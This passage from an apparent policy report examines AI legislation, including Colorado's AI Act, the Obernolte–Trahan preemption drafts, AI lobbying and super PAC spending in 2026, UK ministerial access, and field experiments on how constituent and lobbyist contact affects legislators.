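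One explanation is that the original act was badly drafted. The governor had doubts about it when he signed it. President Trump's executive order threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws can't explain the first delay, because he issued it in December 2025, about four months after legislators postponed the act. The act's requirements were also demanding for deployers, since an employer that buys hiring software may know little about how the vendor built it.

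The other explanation is that its opponents undid it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, and Colorado replaced the law before a court had ruled on either case. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the executive order with narrowing the law. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". If unclear drafting had been the only problem, legislators could have tightened the definitions and kept the testing.

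Both explanations are probably partly right. The dates suggest that doubts about the drafting caused the delay, and that outside pressure had more to do with the repeal. The act was originally due to take effect about 20 months after it was signed, which gave companies time to prepare but also opponents time to organise. Nobody can say whether the 2024 act would have reduced discrimination, because no company ever had to comply with it.

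The replacement moves Colorado closer to the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about, in which most duties fall on the businesses that use AI. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply, since requiring disclosure and human review doesn't set a minimum level of safety. But a vendor now has less legal reason to test its software before selling it in the state.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and state law

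A federal law can backfire by displacing stronger state laws. This was the main dispute over the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for comment on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States would have kept their rules on how people use AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

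In return, the draft would have imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and undergo third-party audits, or face civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The draft would also have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, making it more likely that someone in government could judge the audits.

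One argument for the draft is that a model built in one state is used in all 50. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines". The draft would have extended protections like Illinois's independent audits to people in states with no frontier AI law. The preemption was also temporary, and states would get their powers back after three years if Congress did nothing.

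Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said in December that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and may lead some services to withdraw from a state, as Keith reports. The CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This figure is weak evidence for preemption because, as Broadband Breakfast notes, about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue, which depends on the CCIA's own assumption that AI adoption would speed up.

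Opponents objected first that states would lose authority. Rules on how companies train, test and release models are development rules, so states would have kept authority mainly over what happens after those decisions, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The consumer group Public Citizen condemned the draft for taking away states' power to protect consumers, workers and children. Saxena reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and parts of its law on watermarking AI content. Neither addresses catastrophic risk, so federal safety plans and audits would not obviously replace them.

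The wording was also a problem. If a state required companies to test a chatbot for children before releasing it, a court would have to decide whether the law regulated the chatbot's development or its use. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. Doug Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In three years, the time-horizon measure would double about five times at the seven-month rate and nine times at the four-month rate.

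Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) notes that the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Negotiators could therefore also have weakened the draft's federal duties while keeping its ban on state ones. In the extreme case, only state rules on the use of AI would have remained, and model developers would have had few duties. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 would have displaced state laws without adding comparable federal duties. The June draft was better than that moratorium, but only if the federal duties survived along with the ban on state ones.

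The sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law after seven weeks of comments. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Capitol Releases, called the bill by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, though he still wanted some flaws fixed.

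The July bill would also displace some federal powers. It would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model when a catastrophe is imminent, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this as the only way any federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Developers would gain a clear procedure and a quick hearing, in place of improvised measures like the export-control directive of June 2026. But if the new power proved too narrow in an emergency, officials would have no other way to restrict a model on those grounds.

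Trahan's November rewrite would use "floor preemption", displacing only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. This would largely remove the danger that a federal law would lower protection, although someone would still have to decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might require fewer reports than the federal law but require them sooner. A floor would also give industry much less of the uniformity it wants. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, so supporters of a floor may have to choose between a safer bill and one with enough Republican votes to pass.

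### The argument for waiting and its costs

Dickinson and Frazier would avoid most of these problems by relying first on the courts. Defamation law, for instance, depends on whether someone culpably published a damaging falsehood, so judges can apply it to a chatbot's output without a new statute. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that nobody could have anticipated when writing a law. Dickinson and Frazier accept narrow, temporary statutes for new risks that existing law can't handle.

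They want such statutes to include a sunrise clause, which delays a law until conditions are met, such as an agency having the expertise to enforce it. They doubt that legislators will write laws this carefully, because voters reward visible action more than patience.

Courts can do little about a danger before it hurts anyone. If a developer finds in an internal test that its model can attack power grids, nobody can sue because nobody has been injured. A sunrise clause that delays a law until its agency is staffed also has a weakness, since opponents could keep the law from ever taking effect by denying the agency staff. A latest possible start date would prevent that.

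Waiting also has drawbacks. *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that two years of hearings and expert meetings in Congress produced little more than recommendations. During those years, AI systems became able to clone voices, operate computers and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay is right that no binding federal rule required developers to guard against catastrophic outcomes, but it doesn't estimate how much harm a law would have prevented. It also cites the EU as proof that regulation needn't hamper progress, although none of the AI Act's duties had taken effect when the essay was published in January 2025.

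*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* makes a better argument for acting early. It warns that calls for more evidence can be used to delay rules indefinitely, citing tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Companies often hold the evidence that legislators say they need, and without a law they can decline to share it. The paper therefore recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, incident reporting and independent risk assessments.

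Disclosure and audit rules are probably the best answer to the case for restraint, because they commit legislators to less than detailed safety requirements would. They may also be easier to pass. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September that disclosure and third-party audits already had support from large developers and safety advocates. The paperwork could still go unread, so the law has to pay for people who can use the information.

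When a legislator asks for more evidence, an advocate can reasonably ask what finding would be enough, who will gather the evidence, and by when. A legislator with a real doubt can usually answer. If nobody can name such a finding, more research is unlikely to change the vote.

### Advice for people who want a law

People who plan to ask a legislator for an AI law can find plenty of guidance, but much of it comes from groups with a stake in the outcome. Sponsors publish summaries that present their bills favourably. Trade associations emphasise costs, while groups such as EPIC and Public Citizen emphasise lost protections. Law firms explain what clients would have to do, which is useful but doesn't help much in judging whether the public would be safer. Campaign groups mostly advise on how to reach a legislator and what to ask for. Comparisons of a bill with existing laws, such as Future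 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, are often more helpful because they show what would change.

Carvão and colleagues built a free tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises each of five goals, including safety, civil rights and competition. It can show when a bill with "safety" in its title is mainly about industrial policy. The researchers deliberately don't score whether a bill would work. They warn against relying on commercial chatbots to judge legislation, because the answers vary with the prompt and the model, and the chatbots' assumptions about what matters are rarely visible.

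Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this guidance leads people to ask for better laws. This would be hard to test, because most bills never pass and the effects of the rest take years to appear. A checklist can therefore only help readers look for known kinds of failure. It works best on the text of the bill, since a summary can leave out the definitions and exceptions that determine what a company must do. One bad answer doesn't make a bill worse than no law, and it often points to an amendment that the legislator's staff could draft.

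| Question to ask about the bill | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who is able to fix the problem, and do the duties fall on them? | Only the businesses that use a model have duties |
| Does it require more than large companies already do? | The minimum is below current practice |
| What would the smallest covered company pay? | Every company needs the same audit, whatever its size or risk |
| Can a company avoid it by moving, or by using the model only internally? | Duties depend on where training happens or start only at sale |
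| Who will read the reports, and what can they do about a bad one? | The regulator has no budget, no experts or no power to order changes |
| Which part will go out of date first, and who can change it? | Only a new statute can correct it |
| Which existing laws would it displace, and what would replace them that day? | State duties end before equivalent federal duties begin |
| What is likely to happen if nothing passes? | Neither side can name a likely harm or the evidence that would change its mind |

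## Who lobbies legislators on AI, and with what resources

A legislator working on an AI bill can expect to hear from companies that build AI, their investors, and groups that want AI restricted or used differently. Their aims and budgets vary widely.

### What each group asks for

| Group | Examples | What it mostly asks for | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | One national set of rules, though they disagree about how strict it should be | Direct lobbying, testimony, election spending by some companies and executives |
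| Chip and cloud companies | Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon | Workable export rules, and power and permits for data centres | Direct lobbying, meetings with ministers |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz | Light federal rules that displace state laws | Super PACs |
| Trade associations | CCIA, TechUK | Uniform rules and lower compliance costs | Direct lobbying, published cost estimates |
| Safety groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI | Binding duties on frontier developers or, for some, a ban on superintelligence | Briefings, constituent contact |
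| Trade unions | The UK's Trades Union Congress (TUC) | Protection for jobs and a say in how employers use AI | Meetings, pressure from members |
| Child-safety groups | NSPCC, Molly Rose Foundation | Stronger protection for children online | Meetings, media campaigns |
| Civil-rights and consumer groups | EPIC, Public Citizen | Tests for discrimination, and no federal override of stronger state laws | Public statements, direct lobbying |

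Companies in the same industry often disagree. Nvidia has opposed tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Anthropic has argued for them. Small companies also resent the attention that large ones get. City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back* quotes the head of UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, complaining that "our voice is not being heard".

### What US lobbying disclosures cover

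The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that employ federal lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. They must estimate their spending, including fees to outside lobbying firms, and list the subjects they raised and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

| Company | Latest reported spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July–September 2026 |
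| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July–September 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July–September 2026 |
| Google | About $6.5 million | January–June 2026 |

Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The next three come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Google's comes from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays a Financial Times report. Google's figure covers two quarters, and the company regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter.

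Meta spent slightly more on lobbying in the third quarter than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. OpenAI spent more than $1 million in a quarter for the first time this year, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

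*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the one in the lobbying act. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with theirs, but it doesn't explain why the same three figures would have two different totals. POGO may have added the fees reported by outside lobbying firms to the companies' totals, which should already include them.

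Companies don't have to divide their lobbying spending by subject, so their totals don't show how much they spent on AI. Nvidia also lobbied on 6G networks and quantum computing in the third quarter. Apple spent a record $3.1 million on matters that included tariffs and bills to make app stores check users' ages. Meta runs some of the world's largest social networks, so it has many reasons to lobby that have little to do with frontier models. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying spending probably concerns AI, but that includes subjects such as copyright and electricity prices as well as safety.

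Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a bill in a lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supported it, and that spending doesn't show whether the company got what it wanted. Anthropic, for example, listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill on data centres' electricity costs that the Senate blocked, but the entry doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted it to pass. The filings also don't name the legislators whom lobbyists met, or include election spending and grants to think tanks.

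Trade associations file their own lobbying reports, so a company's report doesn't include all the lobbying done on its behalf. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in federal lobbying from January to March by 11 technology companies and their associations.

### AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Much more AI money goes to elections than to lobbying. Leading the Future, the main pro-industry super PAC network, spent $8 million against one primary candidate, more than five times what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying in one quarter.

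Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry funds. Like Fairshake, it raises a very large sum, spends it against candidates who favour regulation it opposes, and supports allies in both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) describes a main committee with one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors. The network's largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year.

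Public First, whose backers include Anthropic, is the largest network supporting candidates who want stricter AI rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares Public First's results with those of the opposing network.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
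| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan in June. Public First also backed Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act. Both will enter the House in January.

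The industry side's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to the same network, spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. NDTV Profit gives a lower figure of more than $4.1 million. Graham lost, as did two Republican House candidates whom American Mission had backed with more than $500,000, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina.

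A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent more than $1 million against Flint and against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and both lost.

Both networks claimed success after the election. Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First, 85 percent to 59 percent, but this is poor evidence of influence because it had backed many candidates in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost.

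White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. This reflects crypto's record more than AI's, since Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, alone spent $166 million. The AI networks had mostly stayed out of such races. According to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS, the two largest had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, and only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

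The national swing to the Democrats makes Public First's record hard to interpret too. Several of the Republicans it supported lost and its Democrats did better, which is about what one would expect even if its advertisements had made no difference. In the Bores primary, the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, but the $8 million spent against him may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how he would have done if neither side had spent anything. A fair test would compare similar candidates with and without support, which is difficult because the networks don't choose candidates at random.

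Election results also don't measure any influence the super PACs have over legislators they never attack, for example if a member drops a bill to avoid hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Graham's defeat may have made the threat of such advertising less frightening, while Bores's probably made it more so. Researchers have separately run experiments to test whether donations buy access to legislators.

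Public First, which supports stricter AI rules, outspent the opposing group Leading the Future in the midterms, according to Public First's own figures. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more regulation, was therefore wrong about the midterms when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But some of Public First's money came from an AI company, so groups that want stricter rules also depend partly on the industry they hope to regulate.

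Leading the Future plans to spend again in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose industry-backed candidates. However, Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million in September, according to a New York Times report that the Daily Caller News Foundation cites.

### Who meets ministers in Britain

In the UK, ministers control most of the legislative timetable, so access to them usually matters more than access to ordinary members of Parliament. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings that give the minister, the date, the organisation and a line about the purpose, but British records do not show what anyone spent on lobbying.

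A tally of ministerial meetings from late 2024 to late 2025 lists 530 related to AI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), industry outnumbered all other groups by 8.7 to 1. The compilers are allied with a campaign group, so readers have reason to check how they classified the meetings. Some meetings were clearly about AI, such as one in October 2024 when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Uber "to discuss AI adoption and diffusion", according to DSIT (2025). Two days later he met Bharti, an Indian conglomerate, to discuss "growth opportunities and UK environment", which may or may not have included AI.

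Other counts also find that industry dominates. *A lobbying imbalance* (Black, 2026) quotes a Guardian analysis of the two years to October 2025, which included the last months of the Conservative government and Labour's first year. The analysis found that technology companies and their lobbyists attended at least 639 meetings with ministers, compared with 75 for groups campaigning for children's safety online. Google alone attended more than 100. The companies also had more than three times as much access as campaigners for writers, musicians and artists whose work AI developers want to use for training.

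*Revealed*, by the campaigning news outlet Democracy for Sale, counted 161 meetings with the technology industry in Labour's first six months in government. The total includes 47 meetings with senior officials, so it isn't directly comparable with counts of ministers' meetings alone.

The imbalance is sharper in policy on data centres. *Zoned by the Applicants*, by europeanpowell, summarises an October 2026 report he advised on for the anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption. Businesses made up 79.3 percent of the organisations in ministers' meetings about data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers met one trade union and no environmental charity. The TUC and several research institutes got their meetings two working days before the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, when it was probably too late to change much.

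These ratios may have little to do with AI. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that, across six departments, businesses made up 82.6 percent of those meeting ministers and officials, while civil society and consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2 percent. That is about 10 to 1, slightly more lopsided than the AI figure for DSIT. The definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that AI companies benefit from an advantage that businesses generally have in Whitehall.

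Kyle defended his meetings with technology companies by saying "that's how you deliver value for the public". Ministers do have reasons other than regulation to meet them, since the government buys their software and wants their investment. A count of meetings doesn't show whether a company was negotiating a price or trying to weaken a bill.

The published records also omit some important contacts, because political advisers don't have to declare their meetings with companies. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports that it took 12 months of freedom of information requests to confirm meetings between the prime minister's business adviser and six large technology companies. At least four of those meetings covered changes to regulation.

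AI companies also hire former government leaders. *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (Bicer, 2026) lists the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and the former chancellor George Osborne, who joined OpenAI. The committee that vets such appointments barred Sunak from lobbying the government for Anthropic. He can still explain to the company how ministers and officials make decisions, and that advice would not appear in any record of meetings.

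### How industry described AI to the Senate

The lobbying records rarely include what anyone said, but congressional hearings have transcripts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: AI would bring enormous benefits, its development was inevitable, and American companies were advancing national values by building it.

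The second idea, that nothing can stop or slow AI development, has the most direct effect on legislation. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Sam Altman of OpenAI described a choice between releasing the technology gradually and building a very powerful system in secret, then releasing it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". If legislators accept this idea, they can only regulate how people use the technology. IBM's witness asked for this approach, calling it "precision regulation".

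Leach shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways, but not that senators got these ideas from the companies. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush without enough law enforcement, which is closer to arguing for regulation than to repeating the industry's case. The study is also one researcher's reading of the transcripts, and no second person coded the same passages to check the results.

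The study describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but its list is more mixed. It classifies eight of the 21 simply as technology industry and another five as having some past or partial connection to it. Elsewhere it refers to ten industry representatives among 16 participants, which doesn't match the list. The witnesses included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who had signed a public call for a six-month pause. No witness represented a trade union or civil-rights group, which supports Leach's concern about who was missing.

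Dally was right that governments can't recall an algorithm that researchers have already published, even though the claim suits his employer. But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, most of them made by that employer, and governments can restrict who buys them. People in the industry also no longer agree on this. By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who testified at the second hearing, was calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress.

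### Whether companies support the rules they call for

AI companies often say they want regulation, so their responses to particular bills are more informative. At the first Senate hearing, in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should regulate frontier AI, not individual states. In March 2025 the company offered to cooperate with the federal government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame. Its filing for the third quarter of 2026 covers AI safety oversight, but also antitrust protection for companies that share information.

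These positions are consistent if OpenAI prefers one federal law. But opposing state bills while waiting for Congress can leave developers with few binding duties for years. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future make OpenAI's position harder to judge. He gave the money personally, but the group wants a national framework that would displace state AI laws, and a legislator may reasonably wonder whether OpenAI does too.

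Anthropic has been more willing to support state bills. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after legislators made some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 the following year. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, so developers already disagreed publicly before the super PACs began spending.

Critics of Anthropic suspect that it supports rules because they would burden its competitors. Its support for SB 53 doesn't show whether they are right, because endorsing the bill cost Anthropic little. The law mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety plan that Anthropic already had, and on the public estimates that CSIS used, Anthropic might not meet the law's compute threshold. Supporting a bill that required an expensive change to how it trains or releases its own models would be stronger evidence against the critics'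 suspicion.

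## What experiments show about contacting legislators

Lobbying filings and election results can't show whether contact changes a legislator's mind, because organisations choose whom to approach. A group that mostly visits sympathetic members will look persuasive even if its visits do nothing. The success rates that campaign groups such as ControlAI publish for their own briefings have the same weakness. Researchers can avoid it with a randomised field experiment, in which they randomly choose which legislators a campaign contacts and leave the rest as a control group. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the contact is the likely cause. The best-known experiments concern smoking, school bullying, veterans' benefits and student aid, and none involved AI.

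### Emails and calls from constituents

In 2009, Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, published an early experiment of this kind, run with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups, and the coalition's email software asked supporters to write only to those in one group (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). Bergan (2023), in *Seeking Policy Impact?*, estimates that the emails raised support on critical votes by 20 percentage points.

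*Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that tries to estimate what message campaigns achieve, reports that each contacted legislator received only about three emails. Such a small number is less surprising in New Hampshire than elsewhere, because a legislator there represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from few of them about any bill.

The 20-point figure is very uncertain. If the two groups were the same size and about half the legislators would have supported the bills anyway, chance would typically separate the groups by about 9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Adjusting for party or past votes, which this rough calculation ignores, would narrow the range. Small experiments also tend to overestimate effects. With this much noise, a result has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant, so researchers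 who found an effect of 8 points might never have published it.

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether phone calls from constituents affected how Michigan's 148 state legislators voted on a bill to require every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. On behalf of a school health group, a consulting firm called people in the districts of randomly chosen legislators, read them a short description of the bill, and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Legislators in the contacted groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage.

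The firm aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each contacted legislator, spread over two weeks. In an article for the London School of Economics, Bergan reports that the number of calls made no difference, perhaps because state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough. But if the four groups were equal in size, each had only 37 legislators, too few to detect anything except a large difference between the effects of 22 and 65 calls. The experiment therefore doesn't show that calls beyond the first 22 have no additional effect.

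### Policy information from lobbyists

In the experiments that tested lobbyists, they were less effective than constituents at influencing legislators. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer worked with three lobbyists in two unnamed state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators information about pending bills or budget items, such as the fact that a grant programme had funded only half of its applicants the year before. The researchers recorded whether legislators cosponsored the bills in the first experiment, and whether they tweeted their support in the other three.

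| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Legislators | Support in control group | Support with lobbyist | Adjusted effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| Northern state, 2016 | College's in-house lobbyist, email | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| Northern state, 2017 | Same lobbyist, email and post | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
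| Northern state, 2018 | Trade association president, email | 196 | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. In the first three experiments, the top of the 95 percent confidence interval is a gain of only about 3 points.

In the first experiment, a legislative staffer also gave other legislators the same information about the same veterans' bills. Support was 26.7 percent among the legislators the staffer briefed, more than 10 points above the control group, but the gain was only 4 points after adjustment.

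The raw and adjusted figures differ because two bills that were already popular came up unusually often, by chance, among those assigned to the staffer. The researchers assigned each of the 81 legislators to the staffer, the advocate or neither, then drew four of the 16 bills at random for each legislator who was due a briefing. They counted pairs of legislators and bills, so there were 1,296 pairs in total, of which 116 were assigned to the staffer for briefing (four bills for each of 29 legislators). The raw figure for the staffer includes support that the two popular bills would have had anyway. The adjusted figure removes this advantage by comparing support for the same bill with and without a briefing.

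The adjusted effect of 4 points has a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could plausibly be between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 10. On its own, the experiment doesn't establish that the staffer persuaded anyone. Camp and colleagues conclude that the staffer did, partly because Zelizer had found a gain of about 5 points in the same legislature the year before. That earlier result makes their conclusion plausible, but the evidence that legislators trust a staffer more than a lobbyist is weaker than it looks from the raw percentages.

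The experiments in which lobbying failed also have limits. In the second and third experiments, the lobbyist asked legislators in both the treatment and control groups to tweet, but gave the research only to the treatment group. Those two experiments therefore tested whether the information helps and can't show whether asking does. Few legislators tweeted. The lobbyists also made their case late, when the text was largely final, and the three northern experiments left out party leaders.

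Lobbyists may have more influence over which bills reach a vote than over how legislators vote. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin of which organisations supported or opposed each proposal. Lobbying predicted whether a proposal advanced, especially when the lobbying was against it. It didn't appear to win votes in committee, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda. The lobbying was not randomised, so some groups may have opposed bills that were failing anyway. The pattern does fit AI bills, most of which stall without a vote.

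Two other experiments, which Camp and colleagues summarise, suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's staff didn't make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. Yan's experiment is the closest thing to a direct comparison between lobbyists and constituents. Grose and colleagues found that lobbying legislators' staff over dinner raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but lobbying staff in the capitol building didn't work.

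### Who gets a meeting

Telling a congressional office that the people asking for a meeting are donors seems to help them meet someone more senior, but not to get them many more meetings. Kalla and Broockman report the evidence in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives to meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns, to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. The email to 64 randomly chosen offices called the members "local campaign donors", and the email to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

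| Who met the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 3 offices (2.4%) | 5 offices (7.8%) |
| The member or chief of staff | 3 (2.4%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| Any senior official, including a legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 7 (5.5%) | 12 (18.8%) |
| Anyone at all | 55 (43.3%) | 31 (48.4%) |

The counts were calculated from the percentages in the paper. The gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for members and chiefs of staff less than 1 percent of the time, but that result is based on only 11 meetings.

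The emails didn't say that anyone had given to the legislator, so the offices may have been hoping for a future donation. They may also have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. Kalla and Broockman caution that their experiment offers little evidence about what donors gain from such meetings. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, and Congress never voted on it.

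Earlier laboratory experiments had suggested that money hardly mattered. Magee describes two studies by Michelle Chin and colleagues, who asked 69 congressional staff in the first and 96 in the second to fill in a mock diary from a pile of meeting requests. Staff favoured constituents and gave no significant advantage to people from political action committees, which raise money for campaigns. These results may be compatible with Kalla and Broockman's, because Chin compared constituents with committee representatives, while Kalla and Broockman compared constituents with constituents who donate. But staff may also have behaved better in the laboratory because they knew researchers were watching.

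A constituent's name can also affect whether legislators reply. In an experiment with 4,859 emails asking for help with voter registration, state legislators answered 60.5 percent of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3 percent of those signed DeShawn Jackson, a name Americans usually associate with Black men. A later study found a gap of about 6 percentage points between the reply rates for Jacob Smith and Santiago Rodriguez when both wrote in English.

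### What legislators and staff say about their mail

Surveys are cheaper than field experiments and can cover Congress, where researchers have run few experiments on votes. In 2011 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, asked senior staff how much different kinds of contact influenced them. *Writing Your Representatives* reports that staff ranked visits from constituents first, followed by personally written messages, then lobbyists, then form letters, although most said that even form letters had some influence. Letters, emails and calls scored about the same, with calls slightly lowest.

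These answers may not reflect what staff actually do. Staff who work for elected representatives have an obvious reason to say that constituents matter more than lobbyists. According to the essay, lobbyists claim the reverse, and they have an equally obvious reason to. Even honest answers could be wrong, since people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

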